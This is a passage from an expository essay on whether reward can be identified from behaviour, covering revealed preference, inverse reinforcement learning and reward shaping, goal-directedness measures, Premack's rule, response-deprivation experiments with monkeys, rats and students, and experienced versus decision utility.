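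Sen concluded that economists can't tell whether people's choices are inconsistent without looking at their motives. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees that economists have to look beyond the choices, because explaining what someone intends requires referring to the setting in which they chose. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, discusses a modern defence of revealed preference, whose supporters say that Sen's arguments don't damage the theory because it never denied that people have motives. This defence makes the theory more plausible, but its supporters also concede that information about motives has to come from outside the formal summary of choices.

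In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) argues against Gul and Pesendorfer that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices. Schipper's reason is that the theory has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

Politeness is a better explanation than the virtue of refusing $4 only if someone can test it. A guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness should eat it when alone in the house. If refusing $4 feels virtuous, a person who never learns that $4 was available should not get that feeling. An experimenter has to decide which differences between options count before seeing the choices, for the same reason that Skinner's successors have to decide in advance what counts as a response.

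### Working backwards from behaviour

Computer scientists want to recover the reward function itself, not just find some utility that fits the choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual task of finding a good policy for a given reward function. It starts with a policy, assumes that it is the best one available, and looks for the reward function that makes it so.

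Many reward functions fit the same policy, which makes it difficult to infer a reward function from choices alone. A reward function fits a policy if, in every situation, the action the policy selects leads to at least as much total future reward as any alternative. If every situation brings a reward of zero, all actions lead to the same total, so this reward function fits every policy. A person who goes to the gym daily, one who never goes and one who decides by tossing a coin all maximise it.

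Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy does better than other policies by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to get a useful answer, since it excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere whenever another one fits. But the behaviour doesn't show that the person actually has the reward function this rule picks from those that fit.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much experiments could help identify rewards from behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the difference matters no more than counting money in cents instead of dollars. Other ambiguity arises because the experimenter has watched behaviour in only one setting. Someone who walks to the gym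 and then has coffee next door may be going for either. If the café moves across town, the experimenter can see where the person goes.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the setting freely needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function, apart from its units and starting point. The one exception is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits the results of any number of experiments, so they did not require their method to detect it. The method can therefore identify what a person is maximising only if we assume that the person is maximising something.

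One can rule out zero by making a stronger assumption about how people choose. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward no longer fits in some models, in which people choose partly at random but favour options with more reward. In the simplest case,

chance of gym ÷ chance of bed = exp(β × (reward of gym − reward of bed)),

where β measures how strongly reward affects the choice. If the rewards are equal, the person should go to the gym on half of all mornings. Someone who goes on 80% of mornings is four times as likely to go as to stay, so β multiplied by the difference in reward must be about 1.39. The gym does then have more reward than bed. But we obtained this result by assuming that the person favours options with more reward, and even so we can't tell a large difference in reward with a small β from a small difference with a large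 β.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that if people choose in this way, observing them in two sufficiently different settings, or with two different discount factors, is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant.

### Moving reward from one moment to another

Another ambiguity bears directly on whether exercise is pleasant. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell asked how one can change a reward function without changing the best policy. Besides changing the units, one can attach an arbitrary number Φ, called a potential, to each situation, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it,

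new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation).

This is called reward shaping, and engineers use it to reward programs for progress along the way. It doesn't change the best policy because the added rewards cancel out over a whole sequence of moves, except for a starting amount that the program's moves can't affect. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of addition can change the best policy in some setting.

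In the earlier gym example, exercising brought −2, the satisfaction afterwards +5, and bed +1. Let γ be 1 again, and let the potential be 4 just after exercising and 0 in every other situation. The reward for exercising becomes −2 + 4 − 0 = 2, and the reward for the satisfaction becomes 5 + 0 − 4 = 1.

| | Original rewards | Rewards after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Exercising | −2 | 2 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 5 | 1 |
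| Total for the gym | 3 | 3 |
| Staying in bed | 1 | 1 |

With the original rewards, exercise is unpleasant and the person goes to the gym because of how they will feel later. After shaping, exercise is better than staying in bed and the later feeling is a small bonus. The person goes in both cases, so watching them go can't settle whether Byrnes was right to attribute the choice to the thought of having exercised.

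Removing the satisfaction that follows exercise would not show which version is right. Suppose the person has to leave for work as soon as the exercise ends, and so misses the satisfaction. The original rewards now give −2 for the gym and 1 for bed, so the person should stay in bed. The shaped rewards still give 2 for exercising, which alone would favor the gym, but the shaping formula also applies to the move from the gym to work, which now brings 0 + 0 − 4 = −4. The total is −2 again, so the second version also predicts staying in bed, provided it adds that rushing off to work after exercise is awful.

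Whether that addition is legitimate depends on what the reward function takes as input. Amin and Singh let reward depend only on the situation a person arrives in. The −4 would then apply to arriving at work by any route, and the experimenter could check whether the person also hates going to work straight from home. Skalse and colleagues let reward depend on the move as well, so the −4 can be limited to going to work from the gym. This difference is why Skalse and colleagues find that no number of demonstrations can remove the ambiguity, while Amin and Singh find that experiments can remove nearly all of it.

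For many purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues judge a source of data by whether all the reward functions it leaves open lead to the same answer to a given question. A robot that only has to work out the best thing to do can use either version of the gym rewards, but the two versions lead to opposite answers about whether exercise feels better than bed.

### A maximiser, a minimiser and a creature of habit

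All of this assumes that people are reasonably good at getting reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides a person into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A good planner produces actions that bring a lot of reward, but a planner with biases or memory lapses often doesn't. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

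Three very different creatures could all go to the gym this morning.

| Creature | Reward of gym | Reward of bed | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 2 | 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Minimiser | 1 | 2 | Takes the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Goes to the gym whatever the rewards are |

"It went because the gym was more rewarding" is true of the maximiser and false of the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem is general. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour. A person who goes to the gym every day might therefore have a reward function that rewards only whistling, and a planner that fails to maximise it.

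Watching the creatures in new settings may not be enough to tell them apart. Suppose a swimming pool opens, and swimming has a reward of 3 for the maximiser and 0 for the minimiser. Both go swimming. The two will behave alike in every setting as long as options with higher rewards for the maximiser have lower rewards for the minimiser. The creature of habit may still go to the gym, which would distinguish it from the other two, but only if we assume that its habit is to go to the gym. Its habit could also be "swim if there is a pool, otherwise go to the gym".

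Changing the rewards directly would help. If an experimenter adds 2 to the reward of staying in bed, the maximiser will compare 2 for the gym with 3 for bed, and stay in bed. The minimiser will compare 1 for the gym with 4 for bed, and still go to the gym. The creature of habit will also go to the gym. But the experimenter has to know what adds reward. Paying people to stay in bed is a fair test only if we already have reason to think that money is rewarding and that people tend to choose rewarding things.

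If reward is only a number in an explanation of behaviour, there is no real difference between the first two creatures, because the minimiser is just a maximiser with the signs reversed. Engineers often write programs that minimise a quantity, and nobody thinks these programs are perverse. But if reward is a feeling, the minimiser is someone who always does whatever feels worse. That person would be very different from the maximiser, and we would need evidence about their feelings to tell the two apart.

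Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a helper who knows everything a person does, but nothing about their planner, can't rule out a reward function under which the helper's plan is at least half as bad as the worst possible plan. A plan's badness is how far it falls short of the most reward the helper could have obtained. For example, a friend who wakes the gym-goer at six is helping if the gym-goer is maximising reward, but not if they are minimising it.

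### Why the simplest account doesn't settle it

The minimiser and the whistler seem absurd, and the obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function also specifies the behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. So no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The creature-of-habit explanation adds only an instruction to ignore reward and a reward of zero to that description, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. Simplicity also can't separate a maximiser from a minimiser, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the rewards.

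A realistic account of a person would probably be longer. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to separate bias from taste, and people disagree about how to do that.

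This last part of the argument is weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture and support it mainly with examples. Length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that expresses the realistic account in a single symbol. They reply that in any reasonable language the basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, should be short.

Choices alone don't show that people are creatures of habit, because the shortest description of someone's behaviour might include a calculation that weighs pleasure against effort. But the habit explanation can contain that same calculation, as long as it doesn't call any part of it "reward". The two explanations then match on everything the person does and every step of the calculation, and differ only in which quantity, if any, counts as reward. Researchers who could look inside the person would have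 evidence to help settle this, such as whether one quantity rises when the person reports pleasure.

Reports alone don't solve the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. When Alexander says "ugh" at the thought of the gym, we take it to mean that he finds the thought unpleasant, but a sufficiently odd planner might say "ugh" at whatever is most rewarding. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people still judge one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. They infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and how sensibly others pursue it. One such assumption is that people usually groan at things they dislike. This is reasonable, but we can't obtain it from behaviour without first assuming something similar.

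### When preferences guarantee a reward function

One can also ask when a person has a reward function at all, rather than which one. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis* that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

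They represent a goal as preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Since the future is uncertain, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. They prove that a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

- *Completeness.* For any two gambles, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
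- *Independence.* If A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble between B and C, and the reverse also holds.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a fixed amount γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that experience.

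The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty, and they guarantee a utility for each whole history. The fifth is new, and makes it possible to break that utility into rewards for single steps. If t is one step and h is the history that follows it, then

utility(t followed by h) = reward(t) + γ(t) × utility(h).

Ordinary goals can violate these axioms. The person in the pain example violates transitivity. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal such as getting as much of one thing as possible while keeping the average of another above a limit can violate independence and continuity.

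Someone who wants to exercise once a day breaks the fifth axiom. They prefer a workout to a rest at first, but after one workout they prefer a rest to a second. Adding a workout to the start of both histories reverses the preference, so γ would have to be negative, which the axiom forbids. No rule that gives a fixed reward for each workout and each rest can express this goal. The usual remedy is to add "has already exercised today" to the description of the situation. As with the last apple, this is a reasonable redescription, but someone who can add any detail can always find a reward function.

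Earlier research treated a goal as a ranking of policies, so a goal could amount to "behave like this". Bowling and colleagues object that achieving such a goal would take no intelligence, because the system would only have to carry out the policy or restate it in another form. They therefore define goals without mentioning any particular setting. The system still has to work out what to do in the setting it is in, and it can fail.

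This separation also lets Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are irrational, which rests on psychologists' findings that people's choices often break the axioms. They reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. The reply is fair, but then their theorem can't be applied directly to choices. Somebody has to find out the preferences first, and if they do so by assuming that people choose what they prefer, the theorem adds no independent evidence of reward.

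The theorem gives a more definite reward function than inverse reinforcement learning does, since only the reward function's units are arbitrary. It can do this because it uses preferences that people rarely get to act on. In the gym example, exercise had a reward of −2 originally and 2 after shaping. The original rewards therefore rank a history containing only exercise below an empty history, while the shaped rewards rank it above. A person with complete preferences has some ranking of these two histories, but no real choice will reveal it, because nobody can offer them a workout with nothing after it.

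### Comparing a goal with other explanations

The results so far show that it is too easy to find a reward function that fits the behaviour. Some researchers therefore ask whether a goal predicts behaviour *better* than an explanation without one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that attributing beliefs and desires to a system makes sense when it helps predict what the system will do. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a curve, whereas Newton's laws do.

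Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They imagined a triangle moving around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. An "agent" in their sense heads for one of the balloons by the shortest path, with occasional mistakes. A "device" only reacts, and its next move depends on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. Starting from even odds, they calculate

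probability of agent = G ÷ (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the agents, and D is the same average over all the devices. Averaging keeps either side from winning just by containing some member that fits. There are about 280 trillion possible devices even before allowing for mistakes, so one of them will often fit well, but it makes up only a tiny part of the average.

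When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by roughly 900 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all. Behaviour alone can therefore provide evidence against the claim that the triangle was going for the balloon, as well as for it.

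The result depends on which explanations the researchers include. In one test the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents could not change goals, the device explanation was much more probable. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent explanation was more probable. In another test the triangle followed the walls, and the device explanation was more probable, but the list of goals contained only the four balloons, not "stay near the walls". Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already believes.

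MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance. They take a utility function and ask how well it would predict a system's actions if the system were pursuing it with some degree of skill. For a single decision, their measure is

goal-directedness = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)].

Here n is the number of available actions, and p(action) is the probability the utility function predicts for the action the system takes. The prediction has the same form as in the gym formula above, so a larger β means the system pursues the utility more reliably. The logarithms are natural. A score of zero means the utility function predicts no better than chance.

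In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right, at random, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, and the logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move averages 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A 50% prediction for each direction averages log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

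The measure can separate a goal from a habit if the setting varies. Suppose a mouse always turns left, and the cheese is on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese then predicts its moves no better than chance, so the mouse scores zero. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69. A person who goes to the same gym every morning might want exercise or might be following a routine, and we would learn more by watching what they do when that gym closes for a week.

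The score can't separate a maximiser from a minimiser. Because β can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that reaches it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues say one could put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance, which would identify the first mouse as avoiding cheese. That works because we can see where the mouse ends up, but it wouldn't tell us whether the mouse finds cheese pleasant.

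The choice of what to measure matters even more. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, then any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, since we can say that its goal was to act as it did. This is the vacuous claim about reward in mathematical form. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by defining the goal only in terms of results, such as getting the cheese. They also prove that a system scores zero for results it can't affect.

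An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that a goal can fit behaviour well without being the one that produced it. They calculated the best policy for a program crossing a small grid beside a cliff, with a reward for reaching any of several goal squares. When they added more goal squares, the score for the actual reward function fell, because reaching a goal square had become easier and so was weaker evidence that the program was trying to reach one. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the actual reward function did.

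To use the measure, researchers must also be able to run other policies in the same setting, not just record what a system did. The score can change when the setting does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a network's internals might eventually show which results it is aiming at, and do so more reliably than the measure when conditions change.

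## Behavioural experiments that predict reinforcement in advance

Meehl's answer to the charge of circularity was to show that something reinforces one behaviour and then predict that it will reinforce others. This method still requires someone to discover each reinforcer by trying it. In the late 1950s, the psychologist David Premack proposed a way to predict whether one activity would reinforce another before anyone had seen it reinforce anything.

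Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, treated the reinforcement of bar pressing with food as a relation between two activities, pressing and eating. Psychologists usually said that the food pellet reinforced pressing. An experimenter can make eating *contingent* on pressing, so that the rat has to press before it can eat, or make pressing contingent on eating. Premack suggested trying both arrangements to find what distinguishes the ones that produce reinforcement, and he proposed that a more probable activity reinforces a less probable one. The experimenter finds out which is more probable by letting the animal do both freely and recording how much it does of each. Psychologists call this record the baseline.

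Premack let children eat candy or play with a pinball machine. *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement* (Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner, 1967) reports that children who had mostly eaten candy at baseline played more pinball when playing earned them candy. Children who had mostly played pinball ate more candy when eating it earned them time on the machine. Neither group responded to the opposite arrangement.

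### Four monkeys and four devices

In *Rate Differential Reinforcement in Monkey Manipulation*, Premack (1963) tested the rule on four Cebus monkeys named Chicko, Willy, Gimbel and Bimbo. The monkeys could operate four devices on the front of a cage: a lever, a plunger, a door and a second lever that moved horizontally. They got no food for doing so.

Premack first gave each monkey one device at a time, for eight one-hour sessions per device, with four days between sessions on the same device. He then put the devices out in pairs, both free to move, to check that each monkey's order of preference stayed the same when it had a choice. Finally, he locked one device of a pair, and operating the free device unlocked the other for a single use.

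Chicko had the clearest preferences. The table gives his average number of uses per hour.

| Free device | Device it unlocked | Baseline for free device | Baseline for unlocked device | Free device when it unlocked the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunger | Horizontal lever | 78 | 543 | 243 |
| Plunger | Door | 78 | 382 | 214 |
| Plunger | Lever | 78 | 270 | 246 |
| Lever | Horizontal lever | 270 | 543 | 342 |
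| Door | Horizontal lever | 382 | 543 | 467 |
| Lever | Door | 270 | 382 | 245 |
| Door | Plunger | 382 | 78 | 298 |
| Horizontal lever | Door | 543 | 382 | 424 |
| Horizontal lever | Plunger | 543 | 78 | 382 |

In the top five rows Chicko clearly preferred the locked device, and he used the free one more in order to reach it. In the bottom three rows he preferred the free device, and he used it less. Premack ran the final sessions on consecutive days, and monkeys use a device less when they saw it the day before than when they haven't seen it for four days, so these falls don't show that access to the less preferred devices acted as punishment. The five rises occurred despite this effect, which makes them stronger evidence of reinforcement than their size suggests.

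Chicko pushed the plunger almost three times as often when doing so unlocked the door, but he did not use the horizontal lever more when that unlocked it. The door therefore reinforced one activity but not the other, which contradicts Meehl's Weak Law that all reinforcers are trans-situational. Premack thought the law had seemed successful largely because nobody had tested it directly.

The row for the lever and the door requires some judgement. Chicko preferred the door in the first baseline, so he should have used the lever more when that unlocked the door. Instead, his use of the lever fell slightly. Premack counted the two devices as about equal because Chicko had not consistently preferred either when both were free. Premack had collected those data before the final test, so he did not invent this explanation afterwards. Still, the result counts as a failure if the prediction is based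 on the first baseline alone.

The other monkeys provided much weaker support. Willy used all four devices about equally and showed no reinforcement. The rule predicts this, but so does the hypothesis that the devices never reinforce anything. Gimbel's results included a clear failure of the rule. He used the horizontal lever 424 times an hour and the plunger only 131 times, yet when pushing the plunger unlocked the lever, his plunger pushes fell to 82 an hour. Premack acknowledged that in Gimbel and Bimbo the size of a preference had no evident relation to whether reinforcement occurred.

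### When a popular activity fails to reinforce

Eisenberger and colleagues found a failure of Premack's rule that was easier to explain. They let 39 college students press a bar or turn a wheel as they liked for five minutes, and 36 spent more time on the wheel. For the next five minutes the experimenters kept the wheel locked, and each press of the bar freed it for ten seconds. By Premack's rule, those 36 students should have pressed the bar more than before. Of the 18 who had pressed it least in the first five minutes, 14 did, compared with only seven of the 18 who had pressed it most.

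Most of the frequent pressers could turn the wheel for as long as before without pressing more, because thirty presses were enough to keep it free for the whole five minutes. Eisenberger and colleagues concluded that the lock had an effect only when students had to press more than usual to turn the wheel as much as usual.

The next experiment tested whether the wheel's popularity mattered at all. Students had to make ten full turns of the wheel to earn one press of the bar. Of 27 new students, 21 preferred the wheel and would have got fewer bar presses than before unless they turned it more. Premack's rule predicts that these students would not turn the wheel more to earn an activity they did less. But 16 of them did, and the median number of wheel movements, counted in eighths of a turn, rose from 323 to 695.

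The students might have turned the wheel more because they had less opportunity to do anything else. To check this, the experimenters told another group that they could no longer press the bar at all. All eight students whose baselines met the same condition turned the wheel less. The instructions might also have prompted the first group, so in a further experiment with a knob and a lever, the experimenters let students discover the requirement for themselves. Ten of the 12 relevant students still increased the more common activity when it gave them access to the less common one.

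### The response-deprivation rule

In 1974 William Timberlake and J. Allison made this idea the basis of a general account of how animals respond to such restrictions. In their rule, as Heth and Warren (1978), in *Response deprivation and response satiation as determinants of instrumental performance*, set it out, reinforcement occurs when

I ÷ C > Oi ÷ Oc.

A schedule requires an amount I of one activity, the instrumental activity, in return for an amount C of another, the contingent activity. Oi and Oc are their baseline amounts. If I/C > Oi/Oc, an animal that does only its usual amount of the instrumental activity will get less than its usual amount of the contingent one.

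Suppose that a woman with a free evening usually reads for 60 minutes and exercises for 20, so her baseline ratio of reading to exercise is 3. She then follows a schedule that requires six minutes of reading for every minute of exercise. Since 6 is greater than 3, the rule predicts that she will read more than usual. Her usual hour of reading would earn only 10 minutes of exercise, and she would have to read for two hours to earn all 20. She will probably settle for something in between, but the rule predicts only the direction of the change. Premack's rule predicts no increase in reading, because exercise is the rarer activity.

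| Reading required per minute of exercise | Exercise that 60 minutes of reading brings | Predicted change in reading |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Rises |
| 3 minutes | 20 minutes | None |
| 1 minute | 60 minutes | Falls, if she can't refuse the exercise |

Heth and Warren added the prediction in the last row. An hour of reading would commit the woman to an hour of exercise, three times what she wants, so she should read less. If she can refuse the extra exercise, she can read as usual.

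The response-deprivation rule also accounts for Premack's success with Chicko. Each use of the free device allowed one use of the locked device, so I ÷ C was 1. The inequality then holds whenever the contingent activity is the more common one, which is Premack's rule. For Chicko's plunger and horizontal lever, the baseline ratio was 78 ÷ 543, or about 0.14. But Gimbel's ratio for the same two devices was about 0.31, also well below 1, so his failure counts against both rules.

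Premack needed a common scale to compare activities, so he used the share of available time each one took up. By this measure, Chicko had a 0.22 probability of using the horizontal lever and a 0.04 probability of using the plunger. The newer rule doesn't need a common scale, so an experimenter can measure reading in pages and exercise in minutes, as long as the schedule and the baseline use the same unit for each activity.

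### Reversing which activity reinforces which

If the rule is right, an experimenter should be able to reverse which activity reinforces the other by changing only how much of one is required to earn the other. Timberlake and Wozny (1979) tested this in *Reversibility of reinforcement between eating and running by schedule changes*, using rats with access to food pellets and a running wheel. They first measured how much each rat ate and ran in 20 minutes when it could do either. On one schedule, running its usual amount would earn a rat only a third of its usual food, and on the other, eating its usual amount would earn it only a third of its usual running.

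Six rats completed both schedules. On the first, where running earned food, they ran for an average of 521 seconds, compared with 441 seconds when they had only the wheel. On the second, where eating earned running, they ate for an average of 726 seconds, compared with 653 seconds when they had only food. The researchers kept the rats equally underfed throughout, so a change in hunger doesn't explain why they worked for food on one schedule and for running on the other.

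A rat might eat more just because the schedule leaves it less time in the wheel. Timberlake and Wozny therefore gave each rat the same amount of running as it had earned on the schedule, but without requiring it to eat. In one test they made all of this running available from the start, and in another they spread it over the session as the schedule had done. In both cases, the rats ate less than when they had to eat to run. They repeated these checks for schedules that required running to get food, with the same result.

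Heth and Warren showed that the same event could act as a reward or a punishment. Sixteen students had one button that produced five seconds of coloured lights and another that produced five seconds of music. After a baseline period, the experimenters disconnected the music button. Each five seconds of lights now brought one second of music for half the students and 15 seconds for the other half. All eight students who were short of music turned the lights on for longer, and their average rose from 75 to 159 seconds in a four-minute period. All eight who got too much music turned the lights on less, and their average fell from 81 to 37 seconds.

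Some of that fall was unavoidable. With 15 seconds of music after every five seconds of lights, nobody could have watched the lights for more than 60 seconds in total. Heth and Warren also calculated the lights' share of the time when no music was playing, and that share still fell from 58% to 31%.

They also tried to predict the amount of change, by assuming that people keep the total time they spend on lights and music the same. This gives

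time with lights = (Oi + Oc) × I ÷ (I + C).

With one second of music for every five of lights, the lights should take up five-sixths of the usual total. The average prediction was 159 seconds, exactly what Heth and Warren observed. For the other group, the formula gave 43 seconds, and they observed 37. But they calculated the usual total partly from a second baseline recorded after the schedule ended, so they could not have made these exact predictions in advance.

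*Disequilibrium as Determinant of Reinforcement and Punishment Effects* (2024) repeated the experiment using video and sound, again with 16 students. It found the same rise and fall, and the more the schedule disturbed a student's usual balance, the more that student's behaviour tended to change.

### How the three approaches compare

Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, compared how well the methods of Meehl, Premack and the response-deprivation theorists help teachers and therapists identify reinforcers. With Meehl's method, a teacher has to find a reinforcer by trial and error, and a toy that works for a child on Monday may not work on Tuesday. Premack's method replaces this search with a baseline measurement of how much the child does each activity. It led to some useful schemes, such as requiring boys at a summer camp to brush their teeth before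 they could swim. But it doesn't tell a teacher how much toothbrushing to require, and it implies that only a more common activity can reward a less common one.

A classroom study by Konarski and colleagues showed that a reinforcer need not be the more frequent activity. The children coloured far more than they did arithmetic, but when the researchers restricted arithmetic and made access to it depend on colouring, the children coloured more to get it. In a later study of special education students, the researchers made writing and arithmetic each reinforce the other by changing the schedule.

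Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan concluded that the deprivation approach, which they call the disequilibrium approach, accounts for the successes of both earlier methods and also predicts results that contradict them. Timberlake had helped to develop the approach, but he and Farmer-Dougan also reported its failures. Sometimes it predicts reinforcement and none occurs, and sometimes behaviour changes when it predicts no change. Falligant and Rooker, in *Further Analysis of the Response Deprivation Hypothesis*, later applied the model in clinics, and in 2024 Ryan and colleagues reported a successful replication that used it to increase engagement with toys.

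A prediction can fail because another activity substitutes for the restricted one. If a man has to sew before he can read fiction, he may read non-fiction instead and sew no more than before. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan say that such results do not damage their approach. This is fair if someone identifies the substitute in advance, or takes away the non-fiction and finds that the man then sews more. Without either check, citing a substitute only excuses the failed prediction.

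Premack's rule can be defended against counterexamples in a similar way. Killeen (2014), in *Pavlov + Skinner = Premack*, points out that restricting an activity makes an animal more likely to do it when it gets the chance. If "probable" means probable under the restriction rather than at baseline, Premack's rule is consistent with the experiments in which a rarer activity reinforced a more common one. But an experimenter who measures that probability by how hard the animal works for the activity is assuming the result that the rule is supposed to predict.

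Premack had suggested a version that avoids this problem, in which an activity's probability at any moment depends on how much of its usual amount the animal has yet to do. Timberlake and Wozny could calculate this probability from the baseline. If this version were right, the rats for which running became the more probable activity early in the session should have increased their eating most. Timberlake and Wozny found no such relationship, although with so few rats this is weak evidence. A stronger objection is that this version predicts reinforcement even when the schedule preserves the baseline ratio of the two activities, and Premack's own experiments had found none in that case.

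### Predicting choices from other choices

These experiments show that researchers can often predict reinforcement from baseline measurements taken beforehand. But those measurements record what people or animals choose to do when nothing prevents them. Researchers are therefore predicting one set of choices from another, using a rule that doesn't include reward.

The rule predicts one set of choices from a different set, so it isn't circular. The prediction would be wrong if the woman still read for only 60 minutes on the schedule. The rule also does more than summarise her habits, because it can predict how she will respond to a schedule she has never encountered.

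The objection matters more when we ask what the rule explains. If the woman reads for 90 minutes on Tuesday, we can explain this by saying she was short of exercise. The friend could test that explanation by relaxing the schedule and checking whether she goes back to 60. But citing her baseline to explain why she normally exercises for 20 minutes only restates that she does. She may enjoy exercise, be following her doctor's advice, or have got into the habit. The rule makes the same prediction in all three cases, as long as she tries to keep up her usual amount.

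A thermostat behaves similarly. If it normally keeps a room at 20 degrees, we can predict that it will run the boiler for longer when someone opens a window, without supposing that it finds warmth pleasant. Killeen explains the animal experiments by saying that something prevents the animal from doing what it wants to do. The baseline doesn't establish this explanation, though it is a natural one.

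A baseline is also reliable only while conditions stay the same. An animal's needs can change abruptly, as when rats that have run short of salt seek out a salty taste they used to avoid. A baseline taken before the shortage would lead to the wrong prediction, and a measure of the salt in the rat's body would give a better one.

The reversals also make it harder to say that one activity is more rewarding than another. The woman spends three times as long reading as exercising, which suggests that reading is more rewarding, yet she will read more in order to exercise, which suggests the opposite. The two observations are consistent because she may value an extra minute of exercise highly when she has had only ten, and hardly at all when she has had 40. A claim about which activity is more rewarding must therefore include how much of each she has already had. *Disequilibrium in behavior analysis*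 (Jacobs, Morford and King, 2019) accordingly treats disequilibrium as a general theory of behaviour, not as a way of turning a stimulus into a reinforcer.

The rule is also little help in predicting a single choice, such as whether to go to the gym this morning, because it predicts how much of an activity someone will do over a whole session. One could extend it by predicting that a person who usually goes three times a week, and has missed two visits, will be more likely to go on Friday. This assumes that people make up for missed exercise over several days. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report that rats don't seem to keep track of such shortfalls for much longer than 16 minutes, so an experimenter would have to find out how long people keep track of them.

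## Reports of pleasure and pain in the moment

The response-deprivation rule predicts how much a woman will read to earn time for exercise, whether or not she enjoys either activity. But people who say that staying in bed was more rewarding than going to the gym usually mean that it felt better. So the most natural way to define reward without mentioning choice is to call a moment rewarding if it feels good. People can report how they feel, and researchers can check whether they later choose what felt best.

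### Two meanings of utility

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argued that economists had wrongly given up on this idea. When the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote about utility in 1789, he meant pleasure and pain. Modern economists mean the weight an outcome has in people's decisions, which they infer from choices. The paper calls Bentham's notion *experienced utility* and the modern one *decision utility*.

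They illustrate the difference with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility. An economist who knew only which toaster he used each day could not learn about the shocks.

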